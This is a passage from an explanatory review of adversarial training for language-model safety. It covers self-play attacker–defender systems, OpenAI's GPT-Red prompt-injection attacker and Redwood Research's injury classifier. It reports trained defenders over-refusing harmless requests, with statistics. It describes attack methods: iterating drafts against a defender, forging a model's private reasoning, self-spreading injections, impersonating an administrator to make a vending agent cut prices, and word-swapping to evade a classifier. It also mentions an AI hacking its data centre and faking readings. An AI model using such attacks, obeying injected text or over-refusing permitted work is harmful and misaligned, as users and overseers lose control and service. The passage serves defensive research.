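The objection is correct about the theorem but weaker against the trained system, because half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmless and the model loses points for refusing them. The objection doesn't apply to Wen and colleagues' stricter equilibrium if helpful answers to harmless prompts score higher than refusals.

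Over-refusal still appeared in Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues tested their models on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. One version, which didn't reason privately before answering, gave harmful answers to 6% of the harmful requests. But it answered only 47% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for the model they started from.

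### One model in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection is that Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for attack and defence. Let $J_A$ and $J_D$ be the attacker's and defender's average rewards, and $\theta$ the shared weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ that improves the defender changes the attacker's reward by approximately

$$\eta \, \nabla_\theta J_A \cdot \nabla_\theta J_D$$

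If the two gradients point in opposing directions, this product is negative, and improving the defence weakens the attack. For example, after a successful jailbreak, one part of the update makes the attack more likely while another makes the harmful answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training then settles on a compromise in which neither role becomes strong. The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but we need experiments to measure how much strength the attacker loses.

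The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training the attacker's adapter leaves the defender's unchanged. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapters added about 2% to the parameter count, and training took five hours on three Nvidia H200 chips.

The separate attackers were stronger. Against the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they succeeded in 35% of 100 test cases, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. At 7 billion parameters the figures were 24% and 9%. The improvement in the defenders was less consistent. The share of WildJailbreak's harmful requests that succeeded was:

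| Model size | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separate adapters helped a lot in the smallest model, but on this test they did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam in the two larger ones. On DAN, a set of role-playing jailbreaks, they did better at all three sizes. Adapter training was sometimes unstable, and some models ended up producing only strings of exclamation marks. So sharing weights probably weakens the attacker, but a stronger attacker didn't reliably produce a safer defender.

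Researchers also disagree about whether sharing is harmful in principle. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system with one shared model and says its zero-sum scoring stabilises training. Liu and colleagues' attacker sometimes refused to write harmful prompts, which they regard as a useful safety feature. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, see such refusals as a failure of the game, because the defender then has no attack to train on. They add that a model able to write harmful attacks when instructed is therefore unsafe as a defender.

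### A game that isn't zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attack must keep the meaning of the original request. The judge picks the better of two outputs, because language models are better at comparing outputs than at scoring them consistently.

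If each model could set the probability of every text separately, this game would have exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium wouldn't guarantee safety, because AdvGame also penalises the defender for moving away from its reference model. By the formula that describes DuoGuard's generator, an answer's probability at equilibrium is its reference probability times $\exp(R/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where $R$ is the answer's reward. If a harmful answer's reward is one point lower than a safe answer's, AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1 reduces the harmful answer's probability relative to the safe one by a factor of about 22,000, but not to zero.

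In practice AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam on most tests. Paulus and colleagues compared both with the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
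| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Score on Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

The original model's failure rate on WildJailbreak is about 20 points lower here than in La Malfa and colleagues' table. The teams used different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

PAIR and GCG are both adaptive attacks. In PAIR, a language model rewrites a readable prompt in response to the defender's answers. AdvGame's attacker also writes readable text. GCG uses the defender's gradients to find strings that are usually unreadable. AdvGame's attacker never learned to write such strings, and its defender failed against GCG more than three times as often as against PAIR. Paulus and colleagues deliberately exclude unreadable attacks because a separate filter can look for unnatural text. Still, the gap is what one would expect if training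 protects the defender only against the kinds of text the attacker can write.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost more usefulness. It answered 98.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before training, 69.9% after AdvGame and 72.8% after Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 33.6 to 41.0, so the loss was mainly on harmless requests that look suspicious.

Liu and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. Like DuoGuard's generator, their starting model was a version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. Self-play combined with ordinary chat training cut the success rate of harmful WildJailbreak requests from 99% to 24%. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, with the same chat training, cut it only to 43%. But the self-play model answered 81% of the harmless requests, compared with 89% for the model trained on fixed attacks, so some of the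 extra safety may have come from refusing more often.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

If the game itself makes the defender safer, training against an attacker that keeps learning should work better than training against a frozen one. The evidence is mixed. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scored each answer separately had a larger effect, raising the rate to 30.8%.

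Wen and colleagues got the opposite result with MAGIC, which also uses separate models. Their full game reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 70.1% to 19.8%, but training against a frozen attacker reduced it to 12.7%. The full game's advantage was that its model answered 96.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 91.6% for the model trained against the frozen attacker.

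The frozen attackers weren't equally strong, which may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues had already taught theirs 20 ways of rewriting a request. Paulus and colleagues had taught theirs only to produce output in the right format, so it had much more to gain from further training.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, also suggests that the attacker's strength matters. It trained the same Qwen model against attackers of two sizes. After training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, 31.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 21.2% after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The study also found that if both players start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. A defender may therefore win nearly every round only because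 its attacker is weak.

### The hope of covering every attack

Natasha Jaques, one of the senior researchers behind Self-RedTeam, made the optimistic case in a talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025). She argues that an attacker facing a fixed model keeps using the same few exploits. If the defender patches each attack as soon as it appears, the attacker has to find new ones, and she expects it to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". She presents the equilibrium theorem as a step towards a provably safe model, not as proof that current models are safe.

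The mechanism is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, attackers trained against a fixed defender increasingly repeated themselves, for example by repeatedly asking for disinformation campaigns. Self-play attacks were 21.8% more diverse, as measured by differences in meaning. Self-play also gave some protection against attacks spread over several messages, although the attacker had trained only on single messages. Their success rate fell from 76% to 42% for Llama 3.1, but only from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

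Jaques reports up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. In the results that Liu and colleagues added to their paper in August 2025, self-play alone reduced harmful outputs by 3% to 95%, depending on the model and the test. The increase in refusals also varied. Llama 3.1 went from answering 98% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests to 83%.

A more diverse set of attacks can still leave most possible attacks untried. Wen and colleagues report that their game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. But when they tested the finished defender in multi-message conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies worked for 85.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. If this was an equilibrium, it was between two particular networks, and many attacks outside it still worked.

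Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the players' rewards settle after about 500 training steps, but their training method tended to narrow the attacks to a small set of framings. Two techniques for varying the attacker's output didn't solve the problem, because they mostly changed the wording, not the underlying strategy. The team thinks this lack of variety may be why their defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks. Their suggested remedies include a reward for new strategies and a varied pool of defenders, which *GPT-Red* (2026) uses.

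## Does the generator find weak points that people miss?

Perez and colleagues used automated attackers in 2022 because human testers are expensive and miss things. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not that one. Perez's team tried several ways of getting a language model to write test questions, from plain instructions to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The questions exposed offensive replies, text copied from the training data, and needless advice to phone or email real people. Some methods produced more varied questions and others harder ones.

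Later attackers faced the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which summarises a study by Alex Beutel and others, reports that automated attackers often either repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. The repetition, which researchers call mode collapse, results from the reward. Suppose one trick fools the defender 60% of the time and ten others each fool it 50% of the time. If only successes count, the attacker does best by using the first trick every time, so the other ten weak points are never found.

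Beutel's team changed the attacker's reward. A language model first listed specific goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and the attacker earned reward for reaching its assigned goal and for making attacks that differed from its earlier ones. The attacks became more varied and still worked, but this remedy depends on how one measures difference. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to vary their attacker's output, mostly the wording changed.

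*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that OpenAI was using on Atlas by December 2025. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks on things for the user. A much larger attacker followed in July 2026.

### What GPT-Red may change and see

The paper *GPT-Red* describes an attacker of the same name. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, mainly to find prompt injections. The company uses GPT-Red only internally so that outsiders can't exploit its skill at attacking.

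In a direct injection, the user types an attack to try to override the developer's rules, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. In an indirect injection, the attack is in third-party material that an agent reads while working for a user. For indirect attacks, GPT-Red may change a single tool response, which is the text that a tool such as a search engine returns to the agent, or a few ordinary files. It can't change files that hold the user's instructions.

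GPT-Red is usually given the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, and it can try a limited number of drafts on the defender. After a trial, it sometimes receives everything the defender wrote and did, and often the probability the defender gave to each piece of text. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page would rarely learn that much. GPT-Red is therefore a harder test than most real attacks, which helps in finding weak points but makes its success rates a poor guide to the risk in everyday use.

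The team built its attack scenarios from OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, such as browsing, handling email, and writing code. The team interrupted the defender partway through a task and let GPT-Red edit a marked part of what the defender was about to read. This gave the attacker as wide a range of situations as the defender's normal training. Some scenarios used pictures, and in one, GPT-Red generated a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address on it.

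### Testing drafts on the defender

GPT-Red can write and run code in a terminal, and it has a tool that sends a draft attack to the defender. It saves the draft as a file, submits it, reads the defender's response and the judges' scores, then edits the file and tries again.

In one example from the paper, the defender had to pick out the first car brand in a message, and the attacker had to make it pick a different one. The attacker wrote a program that tried five versions of its attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, so it submitted one of the four. In another example, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by asking questions that each ruled out some of the remaining numbers.

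Feedback helps the attacker even without special training. The team gave an ordinary language model a fixed number of tries at making a defender break its developer's rules. The model succeeded more often when it could read each result before writing the next attack than when it wrote all its attacks independently. The advantage was largest when it had many tries.

### One round of self-play

GPT-Red and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

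1. The system draws a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder or send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
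5. The system inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. Programs or language models score the result. GPT-Red earns reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A defender that stopped work at the first sign of trouble would resist every attack, but it would lose the reward for completing the user's task. Refusing everything therefore fails in this game, although it can be an equilibrium in simpler ones.

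The checks in step 4 stop GPT-Red from winning with invalid attacks. A real attacker might control the text of one web page but not the search tool that fetches it, so programs and language models reject attacks that break restrictions such as a length limit or the format of the tool's normal output. In the jailbreak scenarios, the checks also reject a prompt that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

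Some flawed attacks still get through. In one example, the developer had banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The automatic grader would count the Chinese characters as a violation, though the developer probably had no objection to them. This is the same problem as label drift in DuoGuard. The paper describes such tricks as common. OpenAI revised the grading to remove such ambiguities for the tests it added to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model.

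The whole run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The team calls it the largest documented safety training run.

### Why one defender wasn't enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. When there are several defenders with different weaknesses, an attacker does better by adapting to each one. Suppose each of three defenders is fooled by a different trick 60% of the time and by the other two tricks 10% of the time. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds about 27% of the time on average. An attacker that first identifies the defender and then uses the matching trick succeeds 60% of the time.

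The team tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and then replaying each successful attack against the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had apparently learned to tailor them to each defender. When the defenders didn't keep learning too, attackers became good at beating their own defender, but they did worse against unfamiliar ones and were more likely to collapse.

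In a smaller experiment with one learning defender, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to block a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to a new one. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the rules and only later found elaborate attacks. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the two players don't seem to have cycled through the same strategies the way the burglar and the guard with two doors did.

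All this is reasonable evidence that a varied, changing set of targets reduces collapse. It doesn't show how much of the range of possible strategies GPT-Red covers. The claim that the final model's attacks are varied rests on the team's own reading of them. A count of distinct strategies against one defender and against many would be more convincing.

### GPT-Red against human testers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. OpenAI copied the scenarios and had its attacker model, GPT-Red, replace the human attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. None of the scenarios or goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. In its announcement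 of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI reports that the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Part of this gap comes from being able to test drafts against the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without feedback. It did much better with access to the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target by mid-2026. In one of OpenAI's older tests, it resisted only 42% of known attacks, while the largest GPT-5.6 model resisted 91%. Even so, human testers had clearly missed many weak points in GPT-5.1.

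In the second test, attackers had to make a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten tasks. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these tasks or in this set-up, which let it choose which task to attack next and use what it learned on one task in others. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red also succeeded on harder ones. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the test had only ten tasks and three runs per attacker.

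The most realistic test was against Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chatted with customers, tracked stock, set prices and ordered goods. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals. It had to get Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent by making its message look as if it came from an administrator.

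Human fraudsters have long posed as people in authority, so this kind of weakness wasn't new. But GPT-Red found a working version of the attack by itself, and it carried over from the simulation to the real machine. The best repair may be in the application code rather than in the model's training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends that this code check every action against the permissions of the user who asked for it. With that check in place, a customer who convinced Vendy that he was an administrator still couldn't change a price.

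GPT-Red's precursors found at least one kind of attack that was new to OpenAI. An early version learned to write text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, so the defender treated the planted instructions as its own conclusions. These forged-reasoning attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. According to the paper, however, human researchers (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell) independently discovered the same kind of attack at around the same time.

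Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red later found injections that may be more worrying because they spread like a computer worm. An agent that read one copied it into its own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and said it would train future models to resist such injections.

In a footnote, the GPT-Red team warns against concluding that its attacker is better than people in general, since people may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. This is a serious limitation because each scenario fixed the goal and the place for the attack in advance, and GPT-Red only had to write the text. A human attacker can also look for a goal or an entry point that the designers never thought of.

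### What training on the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Weaker attackers had already contributed to earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously from test to test:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
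|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, per query (Sol) | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, per query (Sol) | 3.77% |
| Forged-reasoning attacks | 4.1% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |

The rates in the first two rows are GPT-Red's successes divided by all its queries to the defender, including early drafts. If it needed 25 drafts for each success, its rate would be 4% even if it eventually broke every scenario. The 3.77% therefore can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. Even a rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 queries, so an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. TechRepublic reports that the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on indirect injections, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

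The third row covers only attacks from an attacker that specialised in forged reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This is a large improvement on a weakness that the search had exposed, but the remaining failure rate is about 80 times the average for direct injections.

The team tested GPT-5.6 on material kept out of its training. It measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained the model on the weaker half, and saved the stronger half for the test. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, where the model works on software with many tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the set where it did best. These sets are hard by design, and some of the recorded failures are grading errors. But the attacks still came from GPT-Red,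 so the results don't measure how well the model would resist an attacker with different habits.

The human attacks differed in style. After the team corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted them all. The attacks were a fixed list from the previous year, so nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained without the attacks. The clearest evidence is a smaller experiment on direct injections, in which OpenAI trained a defender against each of three attackers: a frozen language model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. This result agrees with Paulus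 and colleagues' comparison but not with Wen and colleagues'.

GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on jailbreaks of that kind, it did only about as well as GPT-5.5. The company treats those results as provisional, but they suggest that resistance to injections didn't carry over to jailbreaks. Lack of effort on jailbreaks doesn't explain this, since before the release OpenAI had used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests.

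OpenAI checked for over-refusal with general tests of ability and special tasks that would reveal whether the model was rejecting legitimate requests. In the announcement of *GPT-Red*, it concludes that normal abilities were unaffected, but it gives no refusal rates, so we can't compare any losses with those that Self-RedTeam and AdvGame caused. The claim is plausible, at least for agents, because the defender was rewarded for finishing the user's task.

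The paper calls robustness "far from solved". OpenAI had been even more cautious in December 2025, when *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company thought prompt injections might never be fully solved.

### Newer models and an outside test

OpenAI's older injection tests used known attacks, and its models gradually outgrew them. The share of attacks resisted rose as follows:

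| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results against GPT-Red instead. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections per query. It resisted 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI had continued the GPT-Red approach in training Astra, so it trained and tested the model against the same kind of attacker.

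The jailbreak tests separated the two more carefully. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI kept out of the training data. In longer conversations, Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. It also refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so the added resistance probably doesn't come from general caution.

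Gray Swan provided an outside test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its arenas in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, these rates would mean about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. The comparison with OpenAI's 18-fold improvement is rough, because the two tests use different tasks and Astra had extra safeguards switched on in Gray Swan's. Still, one would expect a smaller improvement on Gray Swan's test if training helps most against the attacker that supplied the examples.

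The Gray Swan attacks were also several months older than GPT-5.6, so their creators probably hadn't aimed them at it. GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack in the 2025 collection, but the 2026 attacks covered more areas, including coding and computer use, and each could be tried up to 15 times. Even after training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 was still vulnerable to some attacks already in Gray Swan's collection.

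## Does the classifier learn the rule or only the attacks it was shown?

A classifier trained on a generator's attacks may learn the rule behind the labels, such as what makes a message a threat, or it may only learn to recognise how that generator writes. Either would stop the same attacks next time, but only a classifier that has learned the rule would resist an attacker that writes differently. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, ran into this problem in 2022 with a classifier that had to block every story continuation in which someone gets hurt.

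### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continues fan fiction. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A classifier reads the new sentence and blocks it if it seems to introduce an injury, and the model then tries again, up to 100 times. The paper calls the language model the "generator", but the attacks on the classifier came from people, some of them using a rewriting tool, and from a program that paraphrased earlier attacks.

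The injuries stood in for catastrophes, where even one failure would be too many. Any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader had thought. The attackers could write anything, including sentences the story writer would never produce.

The classifier was a DeBERTa-v3 model with 304 million parameters. It first trained on 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury according to the contractors who labelled them. Three rounds of attack then added new training examples:

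| Attackers | Training examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People writing freely | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrasing | 12,514 | 21% |
| People with the rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets and watched the classifier's score change as they typed. They could submit a snippet if its score fell below 5% and they believed it still contained an injury. In the second round, GPT-3 rewrote their attacks with new names and details, and people labelled the versions that got past the classifier.

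In the third round, contractors started from a snippet describing an injury. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one recorded session, an attacker lowered the score of a scene about searching through dead bodies from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes, switching between the tool's suggestions and manual edits.

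The finished filter blocked any sentence that the classifier gave more than a 0.18% chance of describing an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Human raters still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, probably because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, said in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that he would expect filtering to reduce quality more on tasks with fewer good answers.

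### What the training changed

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Filtered sentences that still introduce an injury (estimate) | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The margins of error on the estimated failure rates with and without it overlap almost completely, and rates this small are hard to measure. Without a filter, the story writer introduced an injury about 2.4% of the time. The filter made injuries roughly 800 times rarer, but the strict threshold had already achieved this before anyone attacked the classifier.

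The training helped against attackers. Later classifiers caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, whereas attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. So the training seems to have fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. Still, the team had hoped for a classifier that never failed, and a contractor using the tool could fool this one in under half an hour.

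The remaining failures also looked milder. One researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which one they targeted. The worst attack on the untrained classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died.

This was less reassuring than it seemed. Another researcher spent about an hour with the same tool and got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies at once. The contractors' attacks were mild partly because they were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and an easy way to do that is to make the injury doubtful.

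After the paper came out, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, called the tone of Redwood's first public account too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression. By then Nate Thomas, a co-author, had taken about 40 minutes to produce another example on which the classifier failed flagrantly. In it, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the sentence continues with an irrelevant list of patrol vehicles and spying methods. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

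### Telltale signs of an attack

dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks and becoming wary of that kind of text. The rewriting tool, for instance, encouraged people to swap in one odd word after another. In the training data, 62% of the tool-made snippets contained an injury, compared with 10% of the ordinary ones. A classifier that could tell only that someone had used the tool would therefore do better by raising its estimate sixfold, even if it understood nothing about injuries.

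The classifier hadn't even fitted the roughly 6,000 human-written adversarial examples it was trained on. When the team tested it on similar rewrites that it hadn't trained on, it rated more than 99% of them as probably harmless, although most contained an injury. dmz thinks the model was too small to learn much from so few examples.

But very few rewrites of this kind got past the filter in the paper's own tests. Both results are possible because the threshold was so low. If training raises the score of a typical attack from 0.1% to 2%, the filter starts to block it, even though the classifier still rates it 98% likely to be harmless. The classifier would only need to learn to give strange phrasing a slightly higher score.

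Redwood didn't test this explanation directly. A test could use the same tool on harmless snippets and check whether the trained classifier blocks more of them than the untrained one does. Contractors needed about twice as long to break the trained classifier even without the tool, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the classifier learned only the tool's style. But it had also trained on attacks that people wrote freely, and Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies, so the classifier may have learned those strategies.

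### Later defences with the same fault

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran tests of this kind on language models trained to resist prompt injection. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. StruQ and SecAlign are two published methods of training a model on examples of injections:

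| Model | Defence | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In many collections of attacks, the malicious instruction comes late in the prompt, and the trained models had apparently learned to treat any late text as suspect. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "override", into a harmless prompt also raised refusals by up to 50%, while inserting technical words of similar length didn't.

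Li and colleagues describe the cause with an inequality. Let $z$ be the label of a prompt $x$, and $\phi(x)$ a surface feature such as its position or wording. They expect a model to rely on the surface feature when

$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Taken literally, this can't happen when the labels are correct, because the intent then determines the label and nothing can be more informative. A weaker condition is enough to cause trouble, though. If the surface feature predicts the label almost as well and is much easier to detect, training will probably settle on it.

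Such shortcuts can also inflate test scores. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models to detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier using activity from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means wrong rankings rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11.

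Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But the drop was also large on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, so recognising the source can't fully explain it.

Even a test on new attacks can be too easy. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), from the same model family as Redwood's, caught every attack built from templates it hadn't been trained on. It caught fewer than half of the human-written injections in a public collection. Another detector, trained on other examples from that collection, caught 98.3% of them.

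How well a classifier detects a new type of attack seems to depend heavily on how similar the attack is to its training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a detector on each type of jailbreak after removing that type from the training data. The detector was nearly perfect on three types that closely resembled the remaining examples. Its performance dropped most on appeals to ethics, the strategy least like the others, though differences in the amount of training data explain part of the variation.

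These experiments make Redwood's suspicion more plausible but can't confirm it, because they involve other classifiers and fixed lists of attacks. They suggest checking any hardened classifier both on harmless text that looks like the attacks and on attacks from people who didn't help produce the training data.

### Redwood's proposed remedies

One of dmz's proposals was to train on the most flagrant failures. The contractors mostly produced borderline cases, so it is unsurprising that the classifier still missed flagrant ones. Redwood could have paid contractors for the severity of the injury in an example instead of for a low score. Ziegler also told Filan that he wished the team had used a narrow definition of injury to judge the finished system and a wider one to train it, with the gap between them as a safety margin. Redwood used the wide definition for both, so its tests were full of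 ambiguous cases.

dmz also wanted to retrain the classifier much more often. Redwood had updated it only once while contractors were attacking it with the final tool, so they could keep using a tactic that worked. With many small batches, the classifier would soon block each tactic and force the contractors to look elsewhere. In the end, only attacks that look like ordinary text would get through, and the classifier would have no telltale signs left to learn. This is a reasonable prediction, but the project itself couldn't show whether frequent retraining works.

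The most ambitious proposal was to change the task so that causing harm requires competence. Redwood's filter could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, even when it was "trying its best". A bigger model would misunderstand fewer sentences, but dmz thought that improvement would teach researchers little about AI systems that cause harm deliberately.

The alternative was to count only vividly described injuries in the new sentence as failures, and to train the story writer to avoid them instead of adding a filter. A weak story writer would then almost never fail, because people and models rarely write a vivid injury by accident. A story writer that did fail would have to know how to describe an injury, so it should be able to learn to avoid describing one. The catastrophes that worry Redwood most also take skill. For example, an AI system might hack the data centre it runs in and show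 its operators false readings.

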